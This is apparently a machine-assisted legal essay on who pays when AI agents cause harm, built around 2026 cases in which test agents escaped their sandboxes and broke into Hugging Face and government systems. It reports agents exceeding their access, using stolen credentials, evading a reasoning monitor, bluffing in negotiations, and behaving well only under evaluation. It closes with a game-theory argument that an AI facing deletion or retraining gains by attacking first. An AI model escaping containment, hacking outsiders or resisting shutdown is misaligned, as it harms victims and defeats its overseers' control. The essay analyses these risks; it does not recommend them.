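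- On 7 July, after OpenAI had made some repairs, the hacking tests resumed. Agents were on the internet again the following day.

OpenAI could reply that it had repaired the flaws it knew about, and that the agents then found one that nobody knew about, not even the software's maker. It could add that the leaders in charge of incidents did not yet understand how the agents were communicating. But OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

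Hugging Face has a good answer because, as in product cases, usually only the general type of harm has to be foreseeable. After agents had escaped in May and taken over the same service in June, another escape was a fairly obvious risk, even though nobody could have named the flaw that the agents would use in July. In May, agents had also used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users to create a repository on its site. In a letter sent to OpenAI on 3 August and published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 state attorneys general likewise argue that the company was "on notice of the risks". They cite press reports that OpenAI's tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

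Causation is a little harder to prove. Hugging Face would need to show that a careful company would have kept the tests switched off for longer, or removed the agents' access to the service, and that this would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI removed the service from its research environment after the attack, so removing it was at least possible.

The claims against Anthropic look simpler in one respect, because someone had left an internet connection open, and checking a connection requires no insight into how an AI model behaves. Anthropic listed careful checks of internet access and live monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It could argue that its partner company, Irregular, shares the blame, because Irregular built the exercises and Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. But Anthropic had reported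 milder reckless behaviour in earlier models, such as searching a computer for users' credentials, and a victim could use those reports to show that the harm was foreseeable.

### Whose losses count

Hugging Face might not get its money back even if it could show a clear breach of the duty of care. Its known costs are mostly staff time, investigators and rebuilding. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases unless it follows from an injury to a person or damage to property. The exceptions differ from state to state. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its servers or data, but copying a file usually leaves the original intact. The company that lost records to Claude Opus 4.7 would have a better argument, if a court accepted that data can count as property.

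Hugging Face may have a stronger claim in contract. OpenAI was one of its customers, and Hugging Face's terms may forbid customers to enter its systems without permission. A party can recover financial loss for breach of contract, normally without having to prove that the other side was careless. If a court treats an agent as the instrument of whoever runs it, as courts have done when software places orders, the break-in could count as OpenAI's own breach. The Australian government would need a similar agreement with OpenAI to bring such a claim.

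Product liability has the same problem with financial loss, because it mainly covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. Hugging Face would also have to show a defect. It could easily suggest a safer design, such as a test environment with no network connection, but OpenAI never sold the test environment. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research only. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but OpenAI tested it with fewer safeguards than the version customers get. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it.

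### Are hacking tests like explosives?

A company that blasts rock with explosives generally has to pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. American courts apply this rule, called strict liability, to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

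Hugging Face could argue that running expert hacking agents without their usual safeguards fits most of that description. Few companies do it, and escapes may happen even with good precautions. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne similarly asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders.

The claim would probably fail because "physical harm" covers only injuries to people and damage to land or tangible things. A judge would have to extend the doctrine to stolen data and the cost of cleaning up computer systems. That would be a big step, since the doctrine might then also apply to companies that test ordinary computer viruses. The argument would be easier to make if an agent had broken into a hospital's systems and shut down its equipment.

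This claim is also somewhat inconsistent with a negligence claim. To prove negligence, Hugging Face would argue that a careful company would have prevented the break-in, but here it would have to argue that care could not have made the activity safe enough. Lawyers often plead inconsistent claims together, but OpenAI's record of missed warnings supports the negligence claim much better than this one.

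### What regulators can do

Consumer-protection law avoids some of these difficulties because a regulator such as the FTC does not have to prove that anybody intended harm. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. An agency could, for example, compare a company's promises about the safety of its tests with what its engineers did. Hugging Face cannot bring such a case, because only the FTC can enforce this part of federal law.

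According to Zweifel-Keegan, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that existing law should come first. Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", meaning that records can show what humans told the system to do.

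Ferguson's example is too easy, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face, and nobody told the agent in Australia to hack anything. His conclusion can still be right, but the reason has to be that people chose the conditions, safeguards and supervision under which the agents ran.

The FTC has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly focuses on safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data and the incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC could also enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House around the same time.

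The companies could quote Ferguson in their defence. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that an unfairness case needs proof of substantial and unavoidable injury. The victims so far are mostly organisations, and the reports describe little injury to ordinary consumers. But Ferguson was objecting to punishing a developer for what its customers might do with a tool, whereas the developers in the 2026 cases were running the agents themselves.

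The 15 attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop hacking tests of this kind until it could show that it could control them. The European Commission is considering its own investigations under the AI Act.

### California bars one excuse

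A Californian law, AB 316, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The law, now California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. It passed in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, the law would sort OpenAI's arguments roughly like this:

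| OpenAI's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agents did it by themselves, so OpenAI is not responsible | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agents would escape | Yes |
| Better precautions would not have prevented the break-in | Yes |
| Hugging Face's security was weak, and its users had exposed their credentials | Yes, to reduce OpenAI's share of the blame |

The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to foreseeability or to someone else's fault. In response, the legislature amended the bill on 2 September 2025. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes the amendment as clarifying which defences and evidence remain available.

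The law does not by itself make anyone liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) stresses that claimants must still prove every element of their case. It found no defendant who had won with the defence, and its only example of one who had tried was Air Canada, in a dispute over its chatbot.

AB 316 may matter most in arguments about causation. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that someone else's independent and unforeseeable act came between its carelessness and the harm. Without AB 316, OpenAI might argue that the agents' choice to attack Hugging Face was such an act. AB 316 appears to rule that out, but it also allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. Judges will therefore have to separate the banned argument that the agents chose to attack from the permitted argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the attack, although both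 rely on much the same facts.

AB 316 also covers businesses that only use AI. If the kitchenware shop's purchasing assistant broke into a supplier's computer to check its stock, neither the shop nor the assistant's vendor could blame the assistant. The shop's owner could still argue, probably successfully, that no ordinary shopkeeper would have expected the break-in. The vendor would find that argument harder to make after the summer of 2026. AB 316 applies only to civil claims, so it does not change the requirement of intent in hacking law.

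### Is there a responsibility gap?

Scholars use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an autonomous system causes harm that no human intended or could specifically have foreseen. If a human tester at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face to pass an exam, the tester would have committed a crime, and OpenAI might well have had to pay as the employer. When an agent does the same thing, there is no guilty employee for whose actions OpenAI could be vicariously liable.

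Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, argues that this kind of harm fits existing law poorly. She distinguishes automated AI, which does what programmers coded it to do, from autonomous AI, which acts on its own judgment. For autonomous AI, she proposes that courts weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the decision that caused the harm. Courts could find either, both or neither responsible, so her test would leave some victims without compensation. The test would be easy to apply in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI was both manufacturer and user.

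The Medicare breach is better evidence of a gap, because whoever asked for research on medical spending could hardly have predicted that the request would lead to a crime. Anthropic's findings also suggest that taking care does not always prevent such incidents. Its checks before release had not shown that such serious misbehaviour was possible. One type of monitor that it built after the incidents checks a model's written reasoning, but it would still have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation.

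The case against a responsibility gap is that careless deployment is a human act, which negligence law already covers. A company that runs huge numbers of agents does not need to predict what any one of them will do. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, about one in 23,500, ended in a break-in. At that rate, someone watching a single run would reasonably expect no break-in, but the chance of at least one across 141,006 independent runs would be more than 99%. The runs were not really independent, since four of the six break-ins hit the same company, and Anthropic learned the rate only afterwards. But a company operating at that scale has good reason to look for rare events and is the only one able to do so.

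The critics of the gap have the stronger argument for most of the 2026 incidents. The Hugging Face attack followed weeks of warnings, and Anthropic's cases began with an internet connection that nobody had checked. Even in the Medicare case, OpenAI was running the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and an agent had already tried to break out of its restrictions while working on a spreadsheet in May. Each published incident also makes the next one more foreseeable, which weakens the excuse that nobody could have known.

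If a developer isolated its agents properly, monitored them live, acted on every alert and still failed to stop a break-in, negligence law would leave the loss with the victim. A legislature could instead make the developer pay regardless of fault, on the grounds that it chose to run the agents and can insure against the risk. The statute would have to cover purely financial loss, or a company in Hugging Face's position would still be paying for its own investigators.

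## Can the law treat an AI as an agent without making it a person?

Negligence law can leave victims uncompensated when an AI agent causes harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. Rules that require somebody to have known or intended something are even harder to apply to software. Suppose the kitchenware shop's purchasing assistant declares a box of kettles as medical supplies to get faster delivery, and the courier company sues the shop for fraud. The courier generally has to show that somebody knew the declaration was false or did not care whether it was true, but neither the shop's owner nor anyone at the assistant's vendor ever saw it. If a human buyer had written the same words, that would have been fraud, and the shop would usually have had to pay.

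Several legal scholars want to close this gap without making AI a legal person. Courts would judge the software's actions at least partly by standards made for people, but humans and companies would be liable.

### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, and worry that this could shield the people who use them from liability. They propose that courts should, where necessary, presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule would require a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they propose that courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

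Courts already use both methods for humans. They treat someone who was substantially certain of causing an injury as having wanted to cause it, and they hold people to contracts as a reasonable person would have understood them.

The case for the second change depends on why courts ever consider what a defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin think the best reason is to protect liberty. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The rule protects some careless publishers because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. A program cannot be afraid, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

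But the company behind the program can fear lawsuits, which was Tone's objection to broad liability for what chatbots write. Ayres and Balkin consider a related objection, that readers have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. They reply that readers' interests do not excuse a human who defames someone with actual malice. That is true, but readers benefit when the actual malice rule protects a human author who was merely careless, and under the proposal they would lose that benefit when the author is a chatbot.

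Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to a chatbot that invents a list of crimes for a real person. They would treat its developer like the maker of a defective product, with duties to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test the system and keep it up to date. A user who published the list would have to take reasonable steps to check it first. Ayres and Balkin cite the case of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. An objective standard makes such claims easier to bring, but in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

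Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. A financial adviser who owes clients the highest standard of care would still owe it when software gives the advice.

### Intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay go further and would let a court treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, then attribute it to the human or company responsible. In their view, legal intent has always been more than a description of someone's state of mind, because courts use it to decide which promises are binding, who deserves blame and which risks call for stricter duties. A company has no mind, yet courts convict companies by attributing employees' knowledge and intentions to them.

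Their example is *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 case about an algorithm that recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video. A federal appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expressive activity, without having to decide whether the algorithm meant anything by it. A law that protects websites from liability for other people's content therefore did not apply.

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers introduced faults, including missing software, blocked file permissions and corrupted settings. They varied the order and severity of the faults over 50 trials. When a command failed, the agent tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, and almost never just repeated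 the command. It did not always succeed, but it never swapped its goal for a different one.

Oddly, the agent succeeded more often when all four types of fault were present than when the faults were mild. Gervais and Nay think severe faults forced the agent to abandon a failing approach. They do not report the success rates, so it is hard to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

The second experiment had two agents negotiate a software licence 100 times. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost down, stay flexible and obtain the source code, while the seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds. The agents also bluffed without being told to, inventing budget limits and cost constraints.

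Gervais and Nay acknowledge that these were controlled tests of a few kinds of behaviour and do not establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. If the true rate of goal-switching were about 6%, 50 trials would still have a 5% chance of showing none. The experiments also lacked a comparison with humans or with ordinary software, such as a satnav, which keeps its destination when a road is closed without any court calling that intent.

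The bluffing is more useful evidence because it bears on what companies should expect. A business that knows its negotiating agent may invent facts cannot easily claim surprise when it does. Gervais and Nay apply this point to criminal law. They would ask whether the people who deployed the software consciously ignored a serious and unjustifiable risk, rather than attribute guilt to the software itself, and they suggest that a company that avoids testing its agent might count as wilfully blind. Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard, by contrast, is worrying if it extends to serious crimes, because it could make criminals of people who were only careless.

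Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system chose its own actions and methods.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing the same objective.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its design predictably led people to trust it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
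- **Deployment context:** whether it worked in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people.

The first two factors describe behaviour that could reasonably suggest a purpose. The third and fifth mostly concern choices a company made, so they are better reasons for holding the company responsible than for calling the software's conduct intentional. Opacity is the weakest sign of intent, because not knowing why something happened is no evidence that it was deliberate. It is a good reason to make the company explain the software's conduct, and Gervais and Nay also suggest that courts could draw conclusions against a company that cannot. They do not weight the factors, and they accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in an injury case but not in a criminal one. This flexibility would make results hard to predict.

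### Reading human fault from the software

*Operational Agency* proposes a more cautious approach, in which a court would treat a system's traits only as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of how the developer, the company that fine-tuned the model, the deployer, the user and any AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the humans and companies.

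The paper illustrates the problem with a user who asks "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The copyright owner cannot sue any of the bots. The user asked for something lawful and may not have known about the copying or been able to supervise it. The developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Both defences are plausible, and if both succeed, nobody is responsible for the copying.

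The graph would help most when records show who chose what. If the developer trained CreatorBot to gather as much material as possible and the deployer switched off a copyright filter, a court could assign a share of the fault to each. The software's goals are weaker evidence of human intent. A log showing that the shop's assistant planned to mislead the courier is good evidence of what the software was doing, but it does not show that the owner or the vendor wanted it to lie. To establish that, a court would still need evidence such as instructions, training choices or earlier warnings.

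### What replaces the employee's wrong?

Vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, seems to offer a simpler solution. Diamantis (2023), in *Employed Algorithms*, would hold a company liable for an algorithm as if it were a human employee, provided the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. Gervais and Nay argue that giving a system a broad mandate should increase a company's exposure to liability, because whoever delegates discretion normally bears the risk of how it is used. In their view, the system's standing instructions could define the scope of its "employment".

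An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has done something wrong. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist while driving carefully, the driver hasn't been negligent, so the employer isn't vicariously liable. The shop's AI assistant owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot breach one. Applying the employment model to AI therefore requires a substitute for the employee's wrong.

One option is a human standard, under which the shop pays if the assistant's conduct would have been wrongful for a human buyer. This fits Ayres and Balkin's rule about replacing people with software, and courts could apply it fairly easily. But AI systems make different mistakes from people. Suppose human buyers approve five dangerous products in every 10,000 orders, while the assistant approves only two, both with warnings that any human would have noticed. The human standard makes the shop liable for both,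 even though its customers are safer than they were with human buyers. This is defensible because an employer also pays for an excellent employee's rare mistake.

A court could instead compare the assistant with other AI systems. If the best available ones also approve two dangerous products in 10,000, the shop would owe nothing. Victims would then need expensive evidence about rival systems, much as they do when they claim a product's design is defective.

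The third possibility is to drop the requirement that the assistant commit a wrong, and make the shop pay for any harm the assistant causes. The shop would then be liable even if the assistant relied on a forged safety certificate that would have fooled an expert. The shop would not be vicariously liable if a careful human buyer on its staff had made the same mistake, so this rule is stricter than the employment model it is meant to copy.

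It is also unclear who the employer is. The shop chooses the assistant's tasks and benefits from its work, but the vendor and the model's developer have much more control over how it behaves. Under Diamantis's test, a large company that runs its own agents is clearly the employer, but a small shop might not have enough control to qualify.

### Legal duties for the software itself

An AI system with its own legal duties could commit a legal wrong by breaching them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose imposing such duties on AI agents. They argue that developers should design agents used in high-stakes settings, especially government, to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law and would refuse illegal orders. Older proposals involved translating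 a few rules into computer code, but current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

The proposal makes an AI agent a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have the rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a partial precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that lack legal personality. For example, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax. But unlike an estate, an AI agent normally has no assets from which to pay what it owes.

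O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them government power. Humans who receive an illegal order sometimes refuse it, report it or leak it, which limits what a corrupt official can do. An agent that obeyed every instruction would remove that check. Liability after the fact would be a weak safeguard in such cases, because the official who gave the order may also control the prosecutors.

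Their proposal is designed for more capable software than the shop's assistant. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the article defines AI agents as systems that can do anything a human can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. But by the same principle, the assistant should have refused to falsify the courier's form even if the owner had asked it to.

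Two American states have moved towards treating AI as an agent without making it a person. *Superintelligence and Law* points out that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both cover the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Both laws describe the model's conduct in the language of criminal law but place the duties on its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues would also impose duties on the AI agent itself.

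It is unclear what the additional duties would achieve. Punishment has little effect on software, so the duties would mainly give developers a target for training and regulators a standard for testing. A legislature could get much of that benefit by requiring developers to build law-abiding agents, without calling the agents legal actors. Calling them legal actors would matter more if courts held deployers liable for their agents' breaches.

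Hernandez Delgado considers the legal part of the idea coherent but doubts that developers can make AI agents keep obeying the law. In published tests, AI agents have deceived people and ignored explicit prohibitions, sometimes while concealing their reasoning. An agent might therefore follow the law when it appears to be under evaluation and break it later. It is also difficult to choose which laws an agent should follow. The law against murder is an easy case, but a business sometimes has good reason to break a contract and pay compensation, and lawyers often disagree about what a statute requires. An agent that refused to act whenever the law was uncertain would be of little use. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step".

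### The courier's fraud claim under each proposal

| Approach | What the court would ask | Likely result for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool framing | Did a human know the declaration was false? | The fraud claim fails |
| Ayres and Balkin | Did the vendor and the shop take reasonable care to prevent false declarations? | Wins against whoever was careless |
| Gervais and Nay | Does the assistant's conduct count as intentional for this purpose, and whose is it? | Probably wins against the shop |
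| *Operational Agency* | What do the assistant's goal, predictions and safeguards reveal about human fault? | Depends on the records |
| Employment model | Would a human buyer have committed fraud? | Wins if the shop counts as the employer |
| *Law-Following AI* | Did the assistant break a law it had a duty to obey? | Shows a breach, but needs another rule to say who pays |

The courier might not need any of these proposals, because its contract with the shop probably requires accurate declarations. The proposals matter more to people who have no contract with the shop, and in cases where proof of intent allows higher damages.

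Every approach in the table also requires a human or company that the victim can find. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan observes that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human responsible for them. None of the approaches would work if someone anonymously set an agent running on rented servers. In such cases, Rajagopalan treats enforcement as the main problem, not the agent's legal status.

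### The case for treating agents as products

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that much of this debate exaggerates how unusual AI is. He asks which rules would give everyone the right incentives to prevent harm, and concludes that they are much the same for AI agents as for ordinary products. Developers choose the training data, the amount of testing and the safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm most cheaply. They can also spread the cost through their prices. An AI agent cannot respond to a financial incentive, so there is no point in holding it liable. Herbosch rejects legal personhood for today's systems, and dismisses discussion of vicarious liability for AI as "misplaced".

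Users should share the responsibility when they understand the risks. A doctor who knows how often a scan-reading system makes mistakes can check its results, so the doctor's duty should be demanding. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot assess every situation the car might meet. A cyclist hit by that car did not choose to rely on AI, and Herbosch would let such victims bring claims against both the developer and the deployer.

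Herbosch also argues that AI is not too unpredictable for negligence law, since only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Everyone knows that a system will misread some scans, even if nobody can predict which ones. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, similarly argues that developers should not escape liability just because the exact way their agent caused harm was new or obscure.

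Causation is a harder problem, because even a well-made system makes mistakes. Suppose a carefully trained AI system for reading scans would miss 8 tumours in every 100, and a carelessly trained one misses 12. A patient whose tumour the second system missed cannot show that the first would probably have caught it, because 8 of the 12 mistakes would have happened anyway. The chance that careless training made the difference is one in three. The usual rule requires a chance of more than 50%, so none of the 12 patients receives compensation.

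American courts have sometimes dealt with this problem in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance. Herbosch suggests extending the idea to AI. If each missed tumour causes $300,000 of harm, each of the 12 patients would receive one third of that, or $100,000. The developer would pay $1.2 million, which equals the harm from the four extra mistakes.

Herbosch thinks current law is inadequate, partly because most bad AI outputs count as design defects, for which liability is not truly strict. Herbosch proposes treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for the resulting harm, and also suggests that courts sometimes count "no AI at all" as a possible safer design. Where AI brings wide public benefits, insurance or subsidies could spread some of the cost. These changes would leave many developers more exposed to liability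 than Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard would.

The argument is weakest in its description of the technology. The article assumes "weak" AI, built for specific tasks with readily identifiable harms, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. That does not describe an agent that broke into a government portal while researching medical spending. Herbosch accepts that foreseeability may become harder to establish as agents become more autonomous. In a shorter piece, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch adds that the law may eventually need to focus more on the agent's own behaviour. The 2026 break-ins suggest that the law already needs to do this for some systems.

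Herbosch's point about incentives still holds for those systems, because only people and companies can respond to the prospect of paying. But product law is little help when a rule depends on knowledge or intent, as in the courier's fraud claim. A court could apply Herbosch's rules to accidents and one of the other proposals to fraud.

### Does calling software an agent excuse its maker?

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, fears that this kind of language helps companies avoid liability. None of the proposals above would have that effect if courts applied them as written, but juries decide many American injury cases, and the word "agent" might influence them whatever the legal rule. Gervais and Nay warn that making AI a legal person could shift blame away from the humans in control, but that treating its conduct as legally irrelevant lets each of those humans use the system's autonomy as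 an excuse.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of such wording. The sale of an AI-generated portrait at Christie's for about $432,000 prompted the study. They first found that people who saw the AI as more humanlike divided credit differently among the humans involved. They then ran an experiment in which they described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. Participants who read the agent description gave less credit to the artist who had used the AI and more to the technologist who had developed it. The agent wording therefore shifted responsibility towards the maker, the opposite of what Ferguson fears.

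Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, found that people blamed an AI more for wrongdoing it was involved in when they saw it as having a more humanlike mind. To encourage this view, Joo had some participants imagine the AI with a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants who saw the AI as more humanlike blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame among the AI, its programmer, the company and others, but not when they rated each one separately.

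The second method is closer to how a jury decides whether a company was negligent, which does not require dividing blame. The first is closer to the next stage of some trials, when jurors divide fault by percentage. But the AI is not a party, and jurors normally cannot assign it a percentage, so any blame they feel towards it must either shift to someone else or go unassigned. Neither study tested which happens.

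Lay opinion is also an unreliable guide to what the law should be. In two studies in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), participants wanted to punish automated agents but did not believe that doing so would deter wrongdoing or give anyone their just deserts. These results suggest that the public may want some visible response when an AI system does harm, but they do not show that punishing software would work.

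These experiments are even weaker evidence about judges, who have to give reasons and follow precedent. Participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas jurors hear both sides, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case. People's intuitions about credit for a painting may also differ from their intuitions about blame for an injury. In court, the choice of label would most plausibly affect how jurors divide fault between a system's maker and its user. If people divide blame as Epstein's participants divided credit, the shop's lawyer would benefit from calling the purchasing assistant an agent, and the developer's lawyer would benefit from calling it a tool.

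## Should an AI system ever be a legal person?

Courts can hold companies responsible for an AI agent's conduct without treating the agent as a person. A few scholars doubt that this will be enough once AI systems can outlive their owners or resist shutdown, and they want lawmakers to consider giving some systems rights and duties of their own. Lawmakers have mostly moved the other way, and two American states forbid AI personhood.

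### Rights and duties that come apart

The law doesn't have to give every legal person the same rights and duties. A company can own property, make contracts and sue, but it cannot vote or marry. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations was a legal person and could bring claims against countries, although it did not have all the rights of a country. Suing the United Nations is much harder, so a legal person can be able to enforce its rights even when hardly anyone can enforce its duties.

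*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can take apart and reassemble. One of its examples is a ship, whose bundle consists mainly of liabilities. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind shell companies in another country, so maritime law lets victims sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear in court and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay it. Another example is New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 after a struggle of more than a century. Its bundle consists mainly of duties that people owe to the river, which the local Māori people regard as an ancestor.

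Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), however, argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that suing a ship is only a way for a court to deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown. American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness", and nobody concluded that these goods were legal persons. They also argue that when a river is given legal personhood, the legal person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river.

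### From "electronic persons" to bans

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission to study several ways of paying for harm caused by robots. Most involved insurance, compensation funds or limits on liability, but the last would give the most sophisticated robots a legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The request was more cautious than its reputation suggests, because it concerned the long run and the same resolution stated that for now responsibility must lie with a human. Parliament's definition of a smart robot also required some physical form, so software like the kitchenware shop's purchasing assistant would not have qualified.

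The Commission never proposed such a status. Parliament itself abandoned the idea in October 2020, when it concluded in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems did not need legal personality. It reasoned that the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them.

Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. Utah's law stops courts and other public bodies from recognising AI as a person. It also covers water, land and plants, so Utah could not make a river a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui. According to Fox News, Missouri legislators have introduced a similar bill on AI.

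Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to marry, own property, lead a business or bear liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Only supporters testified at the hearings in October and November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). The bill was still in committee in April 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the legislative session ends on 31 December. The declaration about sentience adds little to the ban. A legislature can decide who counts as a legal person, but it cannot settle by statute whether a machine feels anything. Legal personhood does not require feeling in any case, since companies have it.

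### Property rights as a reason not to fight

The most detailed argument for AI personhood is about keeping humans safe. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and pursue goals their developers did not want. Under current law such a system is property, so its owner may delete it. The owner would have good reason to, because a replacement with more suitable goals would be worth more. The system therefore has a reason to attack first, which gives humans a stronger reason to do the same.

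Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". An attack by humans includes shutting down or retraining the AI. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking whatever the humans do. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The humans also do better by attacking whatever the AI does, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion.

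Salib and Goldstein consider a right not to be deleted too fragile a remedy. Humans could still make the AI work for them, so the two sides would be dividing the 5,000 that humans get from a one-sided attack. Humans would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 to stop it attacking, and keep more than 3,000 themselves to make the arrangement worthwhile. That is possible with 5,000, but would not be if the total were 4,000 or less. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that costs them money.

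Salib and Goldstein would let an AI system make contracts, own property and sue over injuries to itself or its property. Contracts can benefit both humans and the AI, which might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would have brought. An ordinary court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but the two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because a victorious attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

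### What the peace depends on

This result requires very patient players, because in the calculation the thousandth trade is worth as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally only mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is the better choice. With their numbers, peace fails at any discount above 0.06% per trade. Frequent trading would keep the discount small, but a constant risk that the other side is about to attack has the same effect as a discount.

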